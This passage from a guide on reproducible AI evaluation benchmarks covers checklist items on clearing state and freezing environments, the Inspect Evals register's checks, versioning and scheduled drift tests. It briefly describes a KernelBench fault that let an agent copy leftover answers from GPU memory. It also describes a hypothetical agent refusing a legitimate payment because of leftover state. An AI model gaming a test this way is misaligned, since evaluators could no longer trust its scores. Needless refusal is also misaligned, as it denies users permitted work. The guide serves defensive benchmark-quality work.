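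The network wrote the guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests, not for benchmark authors. The guide leaves out several types of safety test, including tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover the invented package, which counts answers to harmful requests. Its advice on logs and versions applies just as well to such a package, but nobody can cite the guide as a standard the package has to meet.

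According to the guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

### Clearing old state and freezing the environment

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for tests of AI agents, based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and the team's own experience. Benchmark developers can use it during development, and users can apply it to a finished benchmark. Two of its items deal with leftover state and drift.

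Item T.4 requires a benchmark to clear all old data and state before each task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, so an agent's program could copy them by reading beyond the memory assigned to it.

A fresh-clone check would probably not catch this, because the benchmark's own code creates the leftover data during the run, on every machine. A checker can test for state that passes from one task to the next by replaying a task's recorded actions twice, once on their own and once after other tasks. If the scores differ, state has carried over. That test may not reveal an answer left over from the same task, so the checker could also write a dummy agent that searches for the answer instead of working it out.

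In a safety benchmark, state left over from an earlier task can change the result in either direction. Suppose one task puts a fraudulent email in a simulated mailbox and the next is an ordinary request to pay a bill. If the benchmark doesn't empty the mailbox between tasks, the agent may refuse the legitimate payment because it has seen the fraudulent email, or it may pay the wrong person.

Item T.6 requires the environment to be fully reproducible and frozen at release. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on anything that keeps changing, such as external websites. A container image with a published digest meets most of this requirement. A benchmark that needs current information from the web can't meet it, and its authors should say so.

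If a frozen environment turns out to have a fault, the authors should fix it in a new version and keep the old one available, as OSWorld 2.0 does.

Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each checklist item it satisfied and none for the others. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the task setup of seven. They also designed experiments to confirm the faults, which the checklist does not require. Building an image twice gives much stronger evidence for ticking T.6 than reading its Dockerfile does.

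### The Inspect Evals register

Inspect Evals has tried both strict and light entry rules. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. Contributors added their code directly to the library, and maintainers reviewed it. In their older contributor guide, *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, the maintainers aimed for compatibility with Zhu and colleagues' checklist and asked for a comparison with published results.

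For an evaluation to be accepted, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a quality summary, a validity report, and an analysis of the transcripts from each model tested. A maintainer then read the code and suggested fixes. The checklist also has checks for AI agents to perform, but these involve reading the code, not running the evaluation. Someone still had to run it to produce the transcripts, usually the contributor.

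The register replaced this process in May 2026. Authors now submit only a short file with their repository's address and one exact commit. Users clone the repository at that commit, install its dependencies and run it.

#### Entry requirements

The register's user guide from Inspect Evals has three requirements for the authors' repository:

1. It contains a `pyproject.toml` file with a `[project]` table, so that a standard tool can install it.
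2. It declares `inspect_ai`, the Inspect framework, as a dependency.
3. It marks each task with Inspect's `@task` label, so that the framework can find it.

The Inspect Evals background page mentions "4 simple requirements" and attributes them all to the register's own instructions, but the user guide has only three of them. The guide omits the pinning of external assets, such as datasets, and none of its checks covers assets either. An evaluation that downloads its data from the branch "main" could therefore enter the register, and its score could change while its commit stays the same. Authors should still pin their assets, but users shouldn't assume that they have.

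#### What the checks examine

When someone submits an entry, an automated workflow runs five simple checks. If the entry is new or has changed in an important way, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviews the code.

| Check | Made by | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Script | The submission adds no more than ten entries |
| Schema | Script | The entry has the required fields, with valid values |
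| Repository access | Script | The address leads to a public GitHub repository |
| Commit pinning | Script | The entry gives a full 40-character commit identifier that exists in that repository |
| Duplicate | Script | No existing evaluation or task has the same name |
| Task function | Claude | Each task exists where the entry says it does |
| Runnability | Claude | Each task file imports from Inspect and "constructs a Task with a dataset and scorer" |
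| Description accuracy | Claude | The title and description match the code |
| Security | Claude | The code doesn't steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency or run commands unsafely |
| Similar names | Claude | Any evaluations with similar names come to the submitter's attention, without blocking the entry |

The "runnability" check is misleadingly named, because Claude can confirm everything on that line by reading the file. The workflow runs its own code to validate the entry and contact GitHub, but none of the ten checks installs the evaluation, downloads its data or sends a prompt to a model. Under the guide, the human reviewer doesn't have to run the evaluation either.

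Suppose the invented package is converted to Inspect and submitted. The scripts would catch a private repository or an unpushed commit. But the task would still construct a dataset and a scorer without the correction file or the system prompt, so the package could pass every check and give the wrong score. It could also pass if it didn't run at all, for example because of an undeclared library.

An entry can include results, which show that somebody has run the evaluation. Each set of results records the commit that produced it. That commit may be older than the one in the register, so users should compare the two. The workflow skips Claude's review if only the results in an entry change.

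A failed script check stands until the submitter fixes the fault, but a maintainer can overrule most of Claude's objections, including those about security. This is sensible because an AI reviewer will sometimes be wrong about unfamiliar code.

#### Low cost and weaker assurance

Inspect Evals has good reasons for the lighter process. The maintainers found that thoroughly reviewing every submission took too much effort and discouraged contributors. Keeping evaluations in separate repositories also prevents a change to one from breaking another. Authors with a working evaluation can probably list it in an afternoon. A listed evaluation with a pinned commit is easier to find and check than one linked only from a paper.

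In exchange, users get much less assurance. The maintainers call the current quality checks "fairly minimal" and say that most of them inform users without blocking an entry. They are considering minimum standards and a visible quality score. For now, a listing in the register shows that a particular commit is publicly available and that its code looks like an Inspect evaluation.

A short test run would close much of the gap. Inspect has a stand-in model that returns prepared answers at no cost, and the library already uses it in its own tests. From a fresh clone in a clean container, the register could install each evaluation and try five items:

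```
uv sync
uv run inspect eval TASK-FILE --model mockllm/model --limit 5
```

This would expose missing files, dead download links and undeclared libraries, though not a missing system prompt. However, the maintainers would be running strangers' code, and some evaluations need large containers, special hardware or a licence that someone has to accept. The maintainers could therefore label each entry with the result ("ran on this date", "failed during installation") instead of requiring a successful run before listing it.

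### The standards side by side

| Standard | Who applies it | What authors supply | Does anyone else run the code? | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Available badge | Conference reviewers | Materials in a public archive | No | The public can get the files |
| ACM Functional badge | Conference reviewers | Documented and complete materials | Yes | The package worked for the reviewers |
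| ACM Reproduced badge | Conference reviewers or later researchers | Enough to obtain the main results | Yes | The results agreed closely enough to support the main claims |
| USENIX Security, 2026 | The conference's artifact committee | A permanent archive, plus an appendix for the higher badges | Only in the optional phase | The files are available or, for the higher badges, the package worked by the end of the review |
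| NeurIPS benchmark papers, 2026 | Paper reviewers and track chairs | Documented, executable code and described data | Not required | The paper passed peer review |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Evaluators, voluntarily | Nothing | The evaluators run their own tests | There is no pass |
| Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Anyone who assesses a benchmark | Nothing beyond the benchmark | Up to the assessor | The assessor judged that the benchmark satisfies the items |
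| Inspect Evals register | Scripts, Claude and a maintainer | A short file that points to a public commit | No listed check does | The commit exists and its code has the right structure |

None of these standards requires a release to work from a fresh clone on the first attempt, without repairs. Authors who want evidence that theirs does have to arrange the check themselves and publish the log.

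### Version numbers and changelogs

After release, authors need to repair faults without making old and new scores look comparable when they aren't. Inspect Evals gives each task in its existing evaluations its own version number. Contributors should raise it if a change could affect the results or the way people call the task. A changelog records the changes for users.

The international network recommends semantic versioning, which gives each version three numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first goes up for significant changes to the test's design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. This scheme can mislead benchmark users. In the invented package, correcting the scorer raises the count for the same saved answers from 20 to 24. Because the correction is a bug fix, the version would go from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, and a reader could easily assume that scores from the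 two versions are comparable.

The version number should show whether scores are still comparable between releases. Any change that can move a score, however small, should raise the first or second number. The changelog should give the old and new scores on the same saved answers, which costs nothing to compute with a rule-based scorer. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions should raise only the third number.

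When authors fix a fault in their own repository, the register entry still points to the old commit until someone submits the new one. Meanwhile, users of the register keep getting the faulty version, but they all get the same one. By updating the commit, the submitter vouches for the new version, and the guide suggests producing new results if the evaluation's behaviour has changed.

### Who keeps the evaluations running

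*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes the Inspect Evals maintainers' experience with more than 70 evaluations. As the library grew, version conflicts helped convince them that one package couldn't hold everything. Containers or separate environments would have avoided the conflicts but were less convenient.

The library still tests the evaluations it holds. Its ordinary build skips the slow tests. A separate workflow runs heavy tests every night and looks for unlabelled slow or container-based tests. For each change, contributors must also run the evaluation on a few items to confirm that it works from start to finish.

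New evaluations don't automatically get the same protection. Generality Labs maintains a template for them, with automated checks of the code's style, types and packaging. By default, the template doesn't run the evaluation's own tests online, on the assumption that authors run them on their own machines. Authors who use the template should add a job that runs the tests on a clean machine after every change.

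### Two scheduled jobs

Tests that run only when the code changes can't detect drift in a package that nobody edits, so authors need tests that run on a schedule. Two weekly jobs are enough for most packages if each starts with a fresh clone of the same commit in a new container with no caches.

One job installs the locked versions and scores the saved answers:

```
uv sync --locked
uv run python score.py saved-answers.json
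```

The other installs the newest versions that the package's requirements allow, and then scores the same answers:

```
uv sync --upgrade
uv run python score.py saved-answers.json
```

After scoring, both jobs should download the dataset and send a few requests to the model, since a replay doesn't test those steps. If the package's own requirements pin a library to an exact version, the second job can't upgrade it. Authors who want to test newer versions therefore need to loosen those requirements and pin exact versions only in the lockfile.

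| Locked versions | Newest versions | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No fault in the steps tested | Nothing |
| Pass | Fail | A library update is incompatible with the package | Tell users to install from the lockfile, then adapt the code |
| Fail | Pass | An outside service now needs newer software, or a locked file is no longer available | Update the lockfile and confirm that the saved answers give the same score |
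| Fail | Fail | Something that both jobs share has changed, such as a dataset, a website or a hosted model | Try again later, then find the first step that failed |

The OpenAI library's change in November 2023 and the update that stopped GAIA from loading would each have produced the second pattern within a week. The withdrawal of the whale-call competition would have made both jobs fail. The third pattern is less common, but it can occur when a model provider retires an old way of sending requests.

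These are only likely causes. Two unrelated faults can make both jobs fail, and a website may be down for just an hour. The step at which a job stops helps identify the cause. If scoring the saved answers works but the request to the model fails, the authors should check the hosted service before the scorer.

The jobs have to compare the score with the expected one, because a job that only checks for errors would miss a change in scoring. Suppose both jobs finish without errors, but the locked job counts 24 harmful answers and the one using the newest library versions counts 22. A library update has changed the scoring, perhaps by handling spaces or accented letters differently.

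The authors can then compare the two lists of installed packages and search for the cause by upgrading half of the packages that differ, then narrowing the search by half after each run. If one package out of 37 is responsible, and any combination of versions will install, this takes at most six runs. In practice some versions won't install together, so it may take a few more.

A few requests a week can show that a hosted model still responds, but they can't detect a small change in its answers. Authors who want to detect one need to rerun the full benchmark and compare the results against an equivalence margin, and they may do this only once or twice a year because of the cost.

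Someone also has to read the results. A job can fail unnoticed for months if its alerts go to a student who has left the group, and some hosting services stop scheduled jobs in repositories with no recent activity. Authors can show the date of the last successful run on the repository's front page, where users will notice if it is a year old. When authors no longer have time for repairs, they should say so there and give the last commit and lockfile that worked.
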